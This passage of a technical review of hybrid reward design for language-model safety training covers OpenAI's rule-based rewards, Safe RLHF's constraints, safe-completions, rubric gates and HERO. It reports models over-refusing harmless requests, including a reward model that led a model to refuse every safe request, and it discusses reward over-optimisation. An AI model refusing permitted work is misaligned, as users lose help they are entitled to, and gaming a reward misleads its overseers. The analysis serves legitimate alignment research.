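| Hybrid | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.2% |

The hybrid gains 27 points over the helpful-only model when judged by the training propositions, but only 10 when judged by Llama Guard 2. The judges disagree mainly about the helpful-only model, which had never trained against the propositions. For the hybrid, all three results are within a point of one another. If the hybrid had learned to fool the training grader, inflating its score as the objection predicts, Llama Guard 2 should have rated it noticeably lower than that grader did.

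Llama Guard 2 is the most independent of the three, since the team had also used the moderation model to select the prompts and filter the synthetic data. Even the 10-point gain on Llama Guard 2 is far larger than the standard errors, which are well under a point for both models. This is much stronger evidence than the small difference in F1 that the hybrid reward made the model safer.

To measure over-refusal, the team used 198 prompts from XSTest, a public set of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. With GPT-4 as the judge, the hybrid answered 99.5%, the helpful-only model 100%, and the model with human safety data 95.5%. However, Llama Guard 2 classified the hybrid's responses to the WildChat prompts as unsafe about four times as often as those of the model with human safety data.

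### Which part of the method did the work?

Mu and colleagues also trained medium-sized models, using about 0.5% of the large model's computing power, and left out or replaced one part of the method at a time. This comes much closer than Sparrow's ablation to showing what each part contributes. The results come from the internal evaluation, so the outside checks on the large models do not directly cover them. The last column is the share of hard refusals in the ideal style, which means they have a short apology and none of the listed faults.

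| Medium-sized model | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid, fitted weights | 94.1 ± 0.8 | 76.7% |
| Hybrid, small hand-set weights | 93.1 ± 0.9 | 2.9% |
| Hybrid, hand-set weights ten times larger | 92.9 ± 0.9 | 67.5% |
| No preference score on safety prompts | 92.7 ± 0.9 | 74.4% |
| Ideal responses as examples, no rule score | 92.3 ± 0.9 | 0.0% |
| Hybrid, no ideal responses as examples | 92.2 ± 0.9 | 61.7% |
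| Helpful-only preference score | 89.9 ± 1.1 | 0.0% |
| Preference score with human safety data | 85.7 ± 1.4 | 93.8% |

(The paper's appendix appears to swap the separate safety and over-refusal figures for most of these models, since they contradict the text. F1 is unaffected, because it treats the two alike.)

The hybrid model leads the helpful-only model by 4.2 points, about three times the standard error of the difference, but the two models differ in more than the rule score. The hybrid was also trained to imitate the ideal synthetic responses before reinforcement learning, and its reinforcement learning included the safety prompts. A model with both of these changes but no rule score reached 92.3, so more than half of the 4.2 points came without the rule score. The remaining 1.8 points have a standard error of about 1.2.

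The results for refusal style are much clearer. After training on the ideal examples, but before reinforcement learning, 56% of the model's refusals had the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with the preference score alone reduced this to 0%, while reinforcement learning with the rule score added raised it to 77%. The preference reward model evidently did not favour short, plain refusals, so optimising its score undid what the language model had learned from the examples.

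Removing the preference score from the safety prompts lowered F1 from 94.1 to 92.7 and slightly increased over-refusals. This makes sense, since a preference for helpful responses should discourage needless refusals. But the 1.4-point drop in F1 is barely larger than its standard error, and the rules already include propositions about helpfulness, which may have some of the same effect. The result shows only that the preference score adds little on prompts covered by detailed rules. It doesn't test training on rules alone, because this model kept the preference score on all other prompts.

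#### Fitted and hand-set weights

Fitting the weights is the distinctive part of the method, and Mu and colleagues tested it by comparing the fitted weights with weights set by hand. The hand-set weights gave an ideal response 1 point, one with acceptable but imperfect style 1/3, an unacceptable or illogical one −1/3, and a disallowed one −1. In a second version, they multiplied these values by ten.

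In the first worked example, the small weights would raise the ideal refusal from −1 to 0 and lower the disallowed answer from 2 to 1, so the disallowed answer would still win. The large weights would put the ideal refusal at 9 and the disallowed answer at −8, a lead of 17 when the fit requires only 1. Yet the small and large weights had F1 scores of 93.1 and 92.9, both within about one standard error of the fitted weights' 94.1. The experiment therefore does not show that fitted weights balance safety and over-refusal better than a rough guess.

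Both hand-set versions were safer than the fitted one and refused more. The larger hand-set weights made the model about as safe as the one trained with human safety data, with far fewer over-refusals. A developer with a low tolerance for unsafe answers might well choose these weights. The fitted weights have a clear advantage only in refusal style, where they lead the larger hand-set weights by 9 points with a standard error of about 3. This advantage is plausible because style depends on many small propositions whose relative importance is hard to guess, but of all the results, it relies most on the training grader.

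In all these comparisons, Mu and colleagues averaged over five checkpoints near the end of training, and they note that results after reinforcement learning often vary a lot. Differences between training runs could be larger than the standard errors suggest, so training each version several times could easily change the order of hybrid variants that are only 1 or 2 points apart.

#### The mix of prompts

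The trained model's behaviour depends on the mix of training prompts as well as the weights. When the researchers raised the share of prompts that call for a hard refusal relative to those that call for an answer, safety improved but over-refusals increased. Soft refusals were poor in style at first, when there were about a quarter as many prompts calling for them as prompts calling for an answer. Making the two numbers roughly equal improved the style without harming the other safety measures. The weights determine which response to a given prompt scores highest, but how often the model practises each kind of decision depends on the mix. A developer who reports a balancing weight without the mix of prompts therefore leaves out part of how they set the balance.

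### Repairing preference models that like refusals

The same procedure can also correct a preference reward model that scores the worse response higher. Suppose the model gives a refusal 1.2 and a helpful answer 0.7 on a harmless question. For the answer to lead by 1, a feature present only in the refusal needs a weight of −1.5, which lowers the refusal's score to −0.3.

Mu and colleagues added the rule score to two over-cautious reward models. For the model trained with human safety data, this reduced over-refusals by 16 percentage points and raised F1 from 85.7 to 93.9. For the model trained on outdated safety data, it reduced over-refusals by about 10 points, improved safety, and raised F1 from 87.7 to 94.2. Both F1 scores are close to the standard hybrid's 94.1, although the three reward models scored refusals quite differently before the rule score was added. The gains are several times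 their standard errors, making them some of the paper's firmest evidence for the hybrid. A developer may therefore still be able to use an old preference reward model after the policy changes.

The researchers also had to fix the human safety data before these experiments. The first model trained on the data refused every safe request in the evaluation, which gave it a perfect safety score. This happened because only a third of the comparison data for safe requests included a refusal as a bad example, so the reward model's training data contained about three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The imbalance had this effect even though safety data made up just 1% of the reward model's training data. To correct it, the researchers replaced some responses to safe requests with refusals from a list of about 50 and retrained the reward model.

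OpenAI's researchers noticed the fault in the reward model only after reinforcement learning. When they later looked at its scores, they found that it gave needless refusals almost the same reward as helpful answers. The ranking check could have revealed this at the start, since it works just as well on a purely learned reward model.

Even after the repair, the model trained on human data refused about 15% of safe requests in the human evaluation, and more careful data collection might have reduced that further. The 5.4-point gap in F1 therefore reflects the weaknesses of this dataset as well as those of human comparisons in general. But the dataset's weaknesses were hard to foresee, even for a team with experienced annotators and detailed instructions, and a written rule against needless refusals would have been simpler to add.

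### Follow-up work and replication

OpenAI's *Safety RBR Gold Dataset and Weight Fitting Code* (2024) contains the 518 labelled responses, the program that fits the weights, and example synthetic responses with their preference scores. Outside researchers can use it to repeat a fit and inspect the rankings. To repeat the central result, they would also need to train several language models with different rewards and test them on the same prompts.

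Two papers from 2025 work with written safety rules, but neither repeats that experiment. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) select five rules from a pool of 100 for each pair of responses, choosing those that best distinguish the two and are relevant to the prompt. They use the ratings on those five to decide which response is better, then train an ordinary reward model on these choices. The rules influence training only through preference data, the lossy step that Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid. Li and colleagues report that their reward model had the highest safety score on the RewardBench leaderboard in January 2025, and that language models trained with it became safer. So a reward model trained on rule-based labels can work well, but testing the disagreement would require comparing the two routes with the same rules and the same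 language model.

*ENCORE* (2025) bears more directly on the choice of weights. It uses a reward model with a separate output for each rule and decides which rules should count by their entropy, which measures how spread out a rule's ratings are. In one experiment, averaging the five rules selected this way gave an overall safety score of 87.3, compared with 84.3 for five random rules and 76.4 for single rules. Most of the improvement over a single rule therefore came from using several rules, and selecting them by entropy added 3 points. This resembles OpenAI's result, where rough hand-set weights came within about a point of the fitted ones. However, *ENCORE*'s figures are scores for reward models, not for the behaviour of a trained chatbot.

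## Rules as limits or multipliers: constrained RLHF and safe-completions

A weighted sum, even one with fitted weights, lets a high enough preference score make up for a broken rule. A developer can instead set a limit on violations, multiply the rule and preference scores, use the rule as a gate, or transform the scores before adding them.

### Turning a limit into a weight

Let c be 1 if a response breaks a rule and 0 if it keeps it, and let b be the share of violations the developer will accept. The standard way to maximise the average of r while keeping the average of c at or below b is to combine the goal and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

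L = average of r − λ · (average of c − b), with λ ≥ 0

Updates to the language model increase L, while updates to the multiplier λ decrease it. If violations exceed b, the bracket is positive and increasing λ lowers L without bound. If violations stay below b, the bracket is negative and L is lowest at λ = 0, which leaves only the preference score. Training can therefore settle only where the model meets the limit, and λ stays above zero only if the limit keeps the model from a higher preference score.

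In practice, training alternates between two steps. With λ fixed, b is just a constant, so the model trains on r − λ·c for each response. The developer then measures the share of violations and updates the multiplier with a step size η:

new λ = max(0, λ + η · (average of c − b))

Suppose a model can answer a prompt in two ways, one that breaks the rule and leads by 2 points of preference score, and one that keeps it. It starts out writing both equally often, and the KL penalty has a coefficient of 1. Fully trained on r − λ·c, the model breaks the rule with probability σ(2 − λ). With a limit of 5%, the multiplier moves like this:

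| Updates | λ, step size 5 | Violations | λ, step size 20 | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88% | 0 | 88% |
| 1 | 4.2 | 10.4% | 16.6 | under 0.01% |
| 2 | 4.4 | 8.1% | 15.6 | under 0.01% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 6.0% | 12.6 | under 0.01% |
| 10 | 4.9 | 5.2% | 7.7 | 0.3% |

λ approaches 4.94 in both versions, but with the larger step size it first overshoots to more than three times that value, and the model trains for over ten updates under a much stricter rule than the developer asked for.

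At every point in this process, the model trains on an ordinary weighted sum, so even with a constraint, an attractive response that breaks the rule can still outscore one that follows it. The advantage of a constraint is that the developer chooses an acceptable rate of violations, such as 5%, instead of a penalty in preference points whose effect is hard to predict.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this method to language model training in *Safe RLHF*. They aimed to maximise helpfulness while limiting harm, and trained a separate model to score each. Annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each response safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 written categories, such as privacy violations or financial crime.

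The helpfulness part is a standard preference reward model. The harm part, which the researchers call a cost model, learned from both the comparisons and the labels:

loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(±C(more harmful)) − log σ(±C(less harmful))

C is the cost, and the sign in each of the last two terms is plus for a response labelled unsafe and minus for one labelled safe. These terms give the cost a meaningful zero, which comparisons alone can't do. A positive cost means that annotators would probably call the response unsafe, so the developer can set a limit on the cost. The cost model estimates human judgements instead of checking written requirements, so Safe RLHF combines two learned scores and is not a hybrid reward in the strict sense.

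Dai and colleagues first state the limit as a cost of at most 0 for every response, then relax it to a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee the safety of every possible response. In the last two of their three training rounds, they required an average cost of −3 or lower. They update the multiplier through its logarithm:

new ln λ = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit)

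In the third round, λ started at 1 and α was 0.04. If the average cost stayed at −1, which exceeds the limit by 2, λ would rise to 1.08 after one update, 2.1 after seven and 4.0 after ten. Its growth accelerates for as long as the model exceeds the limit. But if a long period of compliance had lowered λ to 0.1, the same excess would raise it by less than 1% per update, so the penalty would at first do little to correct a model that began exceeding the limit again.

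On the researchers' evaluation prompts, the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, the small instruction-following model they started from, to 2.45% for the finished model. Human evaluators also rated the finished model as more helpful. But each round added new preference data, and later rounds added prompts from researchers who tried to provoke harmful responses, so these improvements can't be attributed to the constraint alone.

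A comparison with fixed weights comes closer to isolating that effect. The researchers trained models on r − ν·C with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as Safe RLHF.

This result needs an explanation, because a fixed weight equal to the multiplier's final value should, in the ideal case, produce the same model. The researchers may not have tested the best fixed weight, which could lie between two values on their list, such as 2 and 5. Changing the weight during training may also have helped, as the researchers believe. Or the comparison may have been uneven. Safe RLHF divides its combined objective by 1 + λ, which keeps the strength of the KL penalty constant as λ rises, but the formula for the fixed-weight models has no such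 division. If the researchers applied that formula literally, a weight of 100 also made the KL penalty almost irrelevant, which would hurt those models even if fixing the weight did not.

Annotators agreed with one another 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, compared with 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety when they judged the two separately. Separate judgements therefore gave more consistent data, regardless of how the two were later weighted. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the cost model with a plain safety classifier, and harmlessness improved far less. Yes-or-no labels only separate safe responses from harmful ones, whereas comparisons also rank harmful responses by how bad they are, and the language model apparently benefited from that ranking. A developer who limits violations of a written rule may therefore want a grader that gives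 partial credit.

### Limits on how far a reward should rise

A constraint can also keep training from pushing a reward too high. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, look for the point at which raising a reward stops improving the text, then train the model to reach that point but not pass it.

Moskovitz and colleagues used component rewards that are closer to explicit scores than those of Safe RLHF. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to write the next line of a dialogue. One reward was METEOR, a program that compares the line's wording with a reference reply. The other used a trained classifier to check whether the line had the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. They averaged several other automatic measures of quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

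When they trained on either reward alone, this evaluation score rose until what they call a proxy point, then fell. The best combination of the two rewards differed from the pair of separate proxy points, because the rewards are correlated and training on one also changes the other. A developer who measures a safe maximum for each reward separately can therefore set the wrong limits for the two together.

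Several of their methods use the proxy points as thresholds. One keeps the model as close as possible to its starting point while requiring each reward to reach its threshold. Each reward has its own multiplier, which drops towards zero once the reward is high enough. Another requires each reward to equal its threshold, so training also pushes a reward down if it rises too far. The researchers report that the constraints kept the rewards in their useful range and improved the evaluation score.

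The idea suits rubrics, since a model can keep gaining rubric points while its answers get worse. But finding a threshold requires a trustworthy measure of quality, and Moskovitz and colleagues chose their thresholds using the same evaluation they used to judge the methods. Their approach needs either several preliminary training runs or repeated evaluations during a single run. Collecting human ratings for each evaluation would be expensive.

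### What an average limit permits

Safe RLHF's limit of −3 applies to the average cost, so very safe responses can offset harmful ones. If 90% of responses have a cost of −4 and 10% have a cost of +6, the average is exactly −3, and the model meets its limit even though one response in ten is clearly harmful. Summing scores has a similar weakness, except that the offsetting happens within a single response.

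A rule score of 0 or 1 avoids this problem because its average is the share of violations, which is a good reason to apply constraints to explicit criteria. But if the limit is 5% and 5% of users ask about medicines, the model could break the rule in every one of those conversations and still meet the limit by following it everywhere else. *Every Sample Counts* (2026), which covers training on example responses rather than reinforcement learning, attributes this to using one multiplier for all samples. It proposes giving each sample its own limit and multiplier. That would be harder in reinforcement learning because the model keeps writing new responses.

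Other researchers have replaced the constraint on average cost. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors to Safe RLHF, one that requires a high-confidence guarantee of safety and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Both address the weakness of averages, but they still depend on a learned cost model scoring individual responses correctly.

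The multiplier can also fail to settle. *RedRFT* (2025) reports that a badly chosen step size made it oscillate severely and destabilised training. *Learning When to Act* (2026), which trained controllers for simulated machines with a violation budget of 1%, suggests how bad the outcome can be. On a pendulum task, the best saved version broke the safety condition 7.95% of the time, but the final versions averaged 43.49%, with a standard deviation of 48.55 points across runs. With a spread that wide, some runs must have ended with violation rates near 0% and others near 100%. Language models may behave better, but developers should repeat a constrained run before trusting its final multiplier.

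Moskovitz and colleagues note that the classic convergence guarantee applies to the average over all training steps, and only under assumptions that large neural networks don't satisfy. But developers release a single model, usually from late in training. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) presents a method designed to make the last model converge. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty instead of a multiplier that changes during training.

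### Safe-completions: helpfulness times safety

OpenAI took a different approach for GPT-5. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, had learned to decide whether a request was acceptable and then either answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* shows how this can fail, using a request for the current, battery and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 supplied the details when the request was worded like an engineering problem, but refused when it was worded more bluntly.

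The newer method judges the response instead of the request, and multiplies two scores between 0 and 1:

R = h × s

The safety score s is 1 for a response that follows the written policy and 0 for a severe or definite violation, with values in between for minor or borderline ones. The helpfulness score h counts both doing what the user asked and helping indirectly, with safe alternatives or a well-explained refusal. OpenAI says both scores come from reward models but doesn't explain how it trained them, so h could be a preference score or a holistic score.

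Here are four possible responses to a risky request, with hypothetical scores:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer with some risky detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 |
| Bare refusal | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The full instructions get a reward of zero, but the second response still scores higher than the safe refusal. Halving the safety score lowers the reward as much as halving the helpfulness score, so a borderline violation that halves safety still raises the reward if it more than doubles helpfulness. Multiplication therefore rules out compensation only when the safety score is zero. Otherwise, the result depends on how the safety score grades minor violations. If the second response had a safety score of 0.4 instead of 0.5, its product would be 0.36 and the safe refusal would score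 higher.

In the last row, a bare refusal with no value to the user earns as little as the full instructions, so training would not favour the refusal. When the model must decline a request, the reward favours safety only if a good refusal earns credit for indirect helpfulness.

#### Results

OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. It compared two models that differed only in their safety training, and also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use requests, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. Overall safety on clearly harmless and clearly malicious requests stayed about the same, but it declined slightly on malicious requests about illegal activity.

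Helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use requests, and on malicious ones by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Some of the gain on malicious requests comes from the scale, which gives 1 point to a hard refusal and 3 to a response with concrete alternatives. Only the new method trains the model to offer alternatives. OpenAI also measured helpfulness only on responses that its grader rated safe, so the two methods' averages cover different sets of responses.

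The human evaluation is more convincing. Between three and five reviewers compared each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, without seeing OpenAI's policy or knowing which model wrote what:

| Model | Share of responses judged safe | Share of comparisons won on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled, refusal training | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| Controlled, safe-completions | 0.90 | 0.53 |
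| o3 | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.90 | 0.56 |

Reviewers also gave the lowest safety rating to a third fewer responses in the controlled comparison. The remaining failures tended to be milder. On prompts about dangerous biology, an automated grader judged 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses to be moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. A reward that decreases as violations become more severe would produce this pattern, but a more capable model might too.

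These results are good evidence for safe-completion training as a package, but not for multiplying the two scores rather than adding them, because the controlled comparison also changed the example responses the model learned from before reinforcement learning. Those examples already taught it to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer within safe limits, and a refusal with alternatives. Testing whether multiplying is better would require a third model with the same examples and the same two scores, trained on h + w·s for a range of weights.

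### A sum that requires both

The log-sigmoid transform has much in common with multiplication. Wang and colleagues start from a goal: the trained model should write responses as the original model would, but only those that are good. A response is good if people would prefer it to a reference response, which has probability σ(r − r_ref). Training with a KL penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by exp(reward / γ), where γ is the strength of the penalty. With γ = 1, the reward that produces the desired model is therefore the logarithm of the probability of being good:

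u = log σ(r − r_ref)

For two properties judged independently, the probability of being good on both is a product, and its logarithm is a sum:

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref)

The transform reduces the reward for improving responses that are already much better than the reference. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9%, a difference people would hardly notice. Training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by only 1.01. Far below the reference, the transformed score falls almost one for one with the raw score, so training concentrates on weak responses. In the earlier example of two responses with the same raw total, the transform favours the balanced one over the less helpful one by a factor of about 1.8.

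The sum has no explicit weights, but the references still affect the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Lowering the reference for one makes its score level off sooner, which shifts training toward the other. Wang and colleagues found that the best raw sum weighted helpfulness at 0.6 and harmlessness at 0.4, so they raised the helpfulness reference. A reference is arguably easier to set than a weight, because "better than three quarters of the original model's responses" has a clear meaning.

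Their experiments separate two possible benefits of the transformed sum: requiring both properties and reducing over-optimisation. The transformed sum also outperformed the raw sum when they picked the best of several sampled responses instead of using reinforcement learning. That test left little room for over-optimisation, so the gain probably came from requiring both properties. In reinforcement learning, the gap grew when a weaker KL penalty let the model move further from its starting point, because the raw sum then suffered from over-optimisation. In a separate test on helpfulness, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid function was enough without the other.

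Although both of their scores came from preference reward models, the derivation extends to explicit criteria. For a model trained on good-or-bad labels, Wang and colleagues use the logarithm of the predicted probability directly, with no reference response. If p is a grader's probability that a response keeps a rule, a hybrid version would be:

R = log σ(r − r_ref) + log p

The rule lowers the reward by 0.7 points at p = 0.5 and by 4.6 points at p = 0.01. Since log σ(r − r_ref) can't exceed zero, an excellent preference score can't cancel that penalty. A checker that outputs exactly 0 would produce a reward of minus infinity, so the developer would need to choose a minimum for p, which would set the penalty for a definite violation. The independence assumption is doubtful when a rule requires refusal, because breaking the rule then tends to make the response more helpful.

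*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) describes a related method, PAR, which uses the probability of beating a reference response as the reward, without taking the logarithm. This keeps the preference score between 0 and 1, which also makes it suitable for multiplying by a rule score.

### Gates on essential criteria

Some requirements matter so much that a developer may not want to give partial credit. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model at Huawei to answer questions about images, using a rubric for each question. Their rubrics mark every criterion as essential or additional. The reward has this form:

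R = m_content × m_format × (w₁·s₁ + … + w_K·s_K)

Each of the two multipliers, or masks, is either 0 or 1. The content mask is 0 if the response fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. The format mask is 0 if the response repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. A response that is too long also gets no reward. The part in brackets is a weighted rubric sum, so this is not a hybrid reward. A preference score could replace that sum without changing the masks.

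Yu and colleagues rescale each criterion's scores within a group of responses before applying the masks, so the masks depend on the other responses in the group. They rescale because scores for tasks such as reading text from an image often cluster near the top. In a group where every response does well on a criterion, the weakest gets 0.5 and the strongest gets 1. Suppose scores on two essential criteria range from 0.97 to 0.99, and one response scores 0.98 on both. Rescaling changes both scores to 0.75, so both criteria count as only partly met and a nearly perfect response loses its entire reward. Applying the masks to the original scores would avoid this.

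The model averaged 73.5 over 15 benchmarks before training. Training with only a check of the final answer raised the average to 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 on three training datasets, while the full method raised it to 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2. The full method's gains over the final-answer check are consistent but small. They reflect the detailed rubrics, the rescaling and the masks together, so the contribution of the gates is unknown.

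Gates also magnify grading errors. The grader in this project judged 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but got every criterion right on only 87.3% of responses. In a weighted sum, a wrong verdict changes the reward by that criterion's weight, whereas a wrong verdict on an essential criterion used as a gate can remove the whole reward or leave in place one that should have been removed.

The main drawback of a gate appears when the model rarely passes it. If every rollout for a prompt fails, they all get a reward of zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. With eight rollouts, this happens 66% of the time at a pass rate of 5% and 92% of the time at a pass rate of 1%. When exactly one of the eight passes, it gets an advantage of +2.65 under GRPO whatever its score, so a barely acceptable response is reinforced as strongly as an excellent one. Yu and colleagues kept only training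 questions on which at least one of eight initial responses got no credit on an essential criterion. This filter removes questions the model already answers reliably, but it keeps those on which every response fails.

A weighted sum or a constraint does worse on such prompts because it can reinforce rule violations. If all eight rollouts break a rule, each receives the same penalty λ, which GRPO cancels by subtracting the group mean. Only the preference scores remain, so training favours the violation with the highest preference score, and raising λ makes no difference.

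*Direct Reasoning Optimization* (2025) avoids this by using rubrics to decide which groups of rollouts to train on. It discards groups in which all the answers fail basic requirements. A separate score that includes no rubric points ranks the answers in the remaining groups. The paper describes this as a form of constrained reinforcement learning and reports better results than with the rubric merged into the reward. Filtering helped on a medical task and a text-revision task but made little difference on a contract task, where the required output format made thorough rubric checks hard to write.

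The share of discarded groups also fell during training, so the model increasingly met requirements that were not part of its reward. The filter may have caused this, or the separate score may favour answers that also satisfy the rubric. Discarding a group avoids teaching the model the wrong thing, but the model also learns nothing useful from that group. Tao and colleagues instead use a reward model to rank the failing responses, but restrict its scores to a range below that of any passing response.

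## HERO: a reward model confined by a correctness check

Tao and colleagues at Meta introduced HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization) in an October 2025 paper, which the machine learning conference ICLR published in 2026. In HERO, a checker sorts the answers to a mathematics problem into correct and incorrect, and a reward model ranks the answers within each group. The researchers also trained the same starting model on the same problems using the checker alone and the reward model alone. Their experiments therefore test more directly than those on Sparrow or OpenAI's rule-based rewards whether a hybrid reward works better than either part alone.

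### Two combinations from 2024

Alibaba's Qwen team had already combined a checker and a reward model in a way that keeps correct answers on top. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give the reward as:

R = σ(0.5·r) + v − 1

Here r is the reward model's score, and v is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Correct answers therefore get a reward between 0 and 1, and incorrect ones get a reward between −1 and 0.

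This formula always ranks correct answers above incorrect ones, but the gap can be small. A correct answer with a score of −8 earns 0.018 and an incorrect one with a score of 8 earns −0.018, a difference of only 0.036. Two incorrect answers with scores of 8 and −8 differ by 0.96. In a group with answers like these, the reward model influences training far more than the checker does.

The reward model was also trained using a correctness check. For each of about 618,000 problems, Yang and colleagues sampled six responses, labelled each by its final answer, and trained the model to score the correct ones above the incorrect ones. The training never compared two correct responses or two incorrect ones, but the formula uses the scores to make those comparisons. Within either group, a high score means roughly that a response looks like a correct one. That could still be useful, for instance to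 lower the reward for a lucky guess or raise it for a correct answer that the checker wrongly marked incorrect.

For reinforcement learning, the team kept only problems that its earlier models had solved in two to five of eight attempts, and sampled 32 responses to each. At a pass rate of two in eight, all 32 would fail about once in 10,000 prompts, so at least early in training the reward model rarely had to break a complete tie. The evaluations show that the reward model's scores are informative. When it picked one of eight responses from the seven-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on seven English benchmarks was 68.9%, compared with 66.2% for a majority vote and 62.9% for a single response. The evaluations compare finished models, so they don't show whether the combination beat the checker alone.

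Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI tested a different combination for its Tülu 3 models and advised against it. The standard Tülu 3 method gives a response 10 points for passing a check and nothing otherwise. *Tulu 3* (2024) also tested adding a reward model's score to those points, using PPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at six strengths of KL penalty. The checker alone did better on GSM8K, and average results across all benchmarks were noisier with the scores added.

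That advice is broader than the test behind it. GSM8K answers are single numbers, which a program can check easily, and the final 8B model already solved 84.3% of the test problems before this stage of training, so a reward model had little to add. The developers also tried only a plain sum of the two rewards. They still used the reward model as the starting point for the network that predicts rewards in PPO, which gave better results on GSM8K and on average than starting that network from the language model.

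### Two narrow ranges

HERO rescales the reward model's scores separately for accepted and rejected responses:

accepted: R = 1 − b + 2b · (r − min) / (max − min)

rejected: R = −a + 2a · (r − min) / (max − min)

The minimum and maximum cover only responses to the same prompt with the same verdict. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Accepted responses get rewards between 1 − b and 1 + b, and rejected ones between −a and a. The table shows four responses under HERO with a = b = 0.05, under the Qwen2.5-Math formula, and under a plain sum that weights the checker and the reward model at 0.5 each.

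| Response | Checker | Reward model score | HERO | Qwen2.5-Math | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 8 | 1.05 | 0.98 | 4.5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 2.0 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0.05 | −0.08 | 2.5 |
| D | 0 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.62 | −0.5 |

The plain sum ranks the rejected response C above the accepted response B. HERO keeps them 0.9 apart, the smallest gap this range allows between an accepted and a rejected response. Tao and colleagues set a and b to 0.05 for problems that are easy to check and to 0.1 for hard or mixed ones. Their definition allows values up to 1, but accepted responses are guaranteed to score above rejected ones only while a + b is below 1. If both were 0.6, a rejected response could earn 0.6 and an accepted one 0.4.

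Preference scores have no natural zero or unit. Rescaling solves this problem by using only a response's relative position between the lowest and highest scores, but it also makes small differences look as large as big ones. Two rejected responses with scores of 5.00 and 5.01 receive rewards of −0.05 and 0.05, the same as two with scores of −1 and 5.

The guarantee also depends on the checker's verdict, which may be wrong. If C is correct but written in a format the checker doesn't recognise, it still earns at most 0.05, and training discourages it almost as strongly as it would a wrong answer.

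HERO then multiplies all rewards for a prompt by a weight that depends on how much the reward model's scores vary:

weight = w_min + (w_max − w_min) · σ(k · (spread − average spread))

The spread is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt, and the average is a running average of the spread over the training so far. Tao and colleagues want training to concentrate on prompts where responses differ most. Their main text gives weights from 0.5 to 2 with k = 5, and their appendix gives 0.4 to 3 with k = 6. With the appendix values, a spread half a point above average produces a weight of 2.9, and a spread half a point below produces 0.5. Since this reward model's scores often differ by several points, the weight is often close to its minimum or maximum.

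### HERO against its two parts

Tao and colleagues trained two language models, Qwen3-4B-Base and the weaker OctoThinker-8B-Hybrid-Base. They first trained each model to imitate 2,000 correct solutions it had written. They then used reinforcement learning on 2,000 easy-to-check problems, 2,000 hard-to-check problems, or 1,000 of each.

Four of the test sets have answers that a program can check. The other two are HardVerify-Math, the 250 problems the researchers had also used to compare checkers, and about 750 questions from TextBookReasoning. For these two, an OpenAI model judged whether the final answer matched the reference. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

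| Language model | Training problems | Checkable tests: reward model | Checker | HERO | Hard-to-check tests: reward model | Checker | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | Hard to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | Mixed | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Easy to check | 38.1 | 37.6 | 40.1 | 28.7 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
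| OctoThinker-8B | Hard to check | 35.4 | 34.6 | 41.0 | 30.9 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
| OctoThinker-8B | Mixed | 35.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 | 30.1 | 28.2 | 33.2 |

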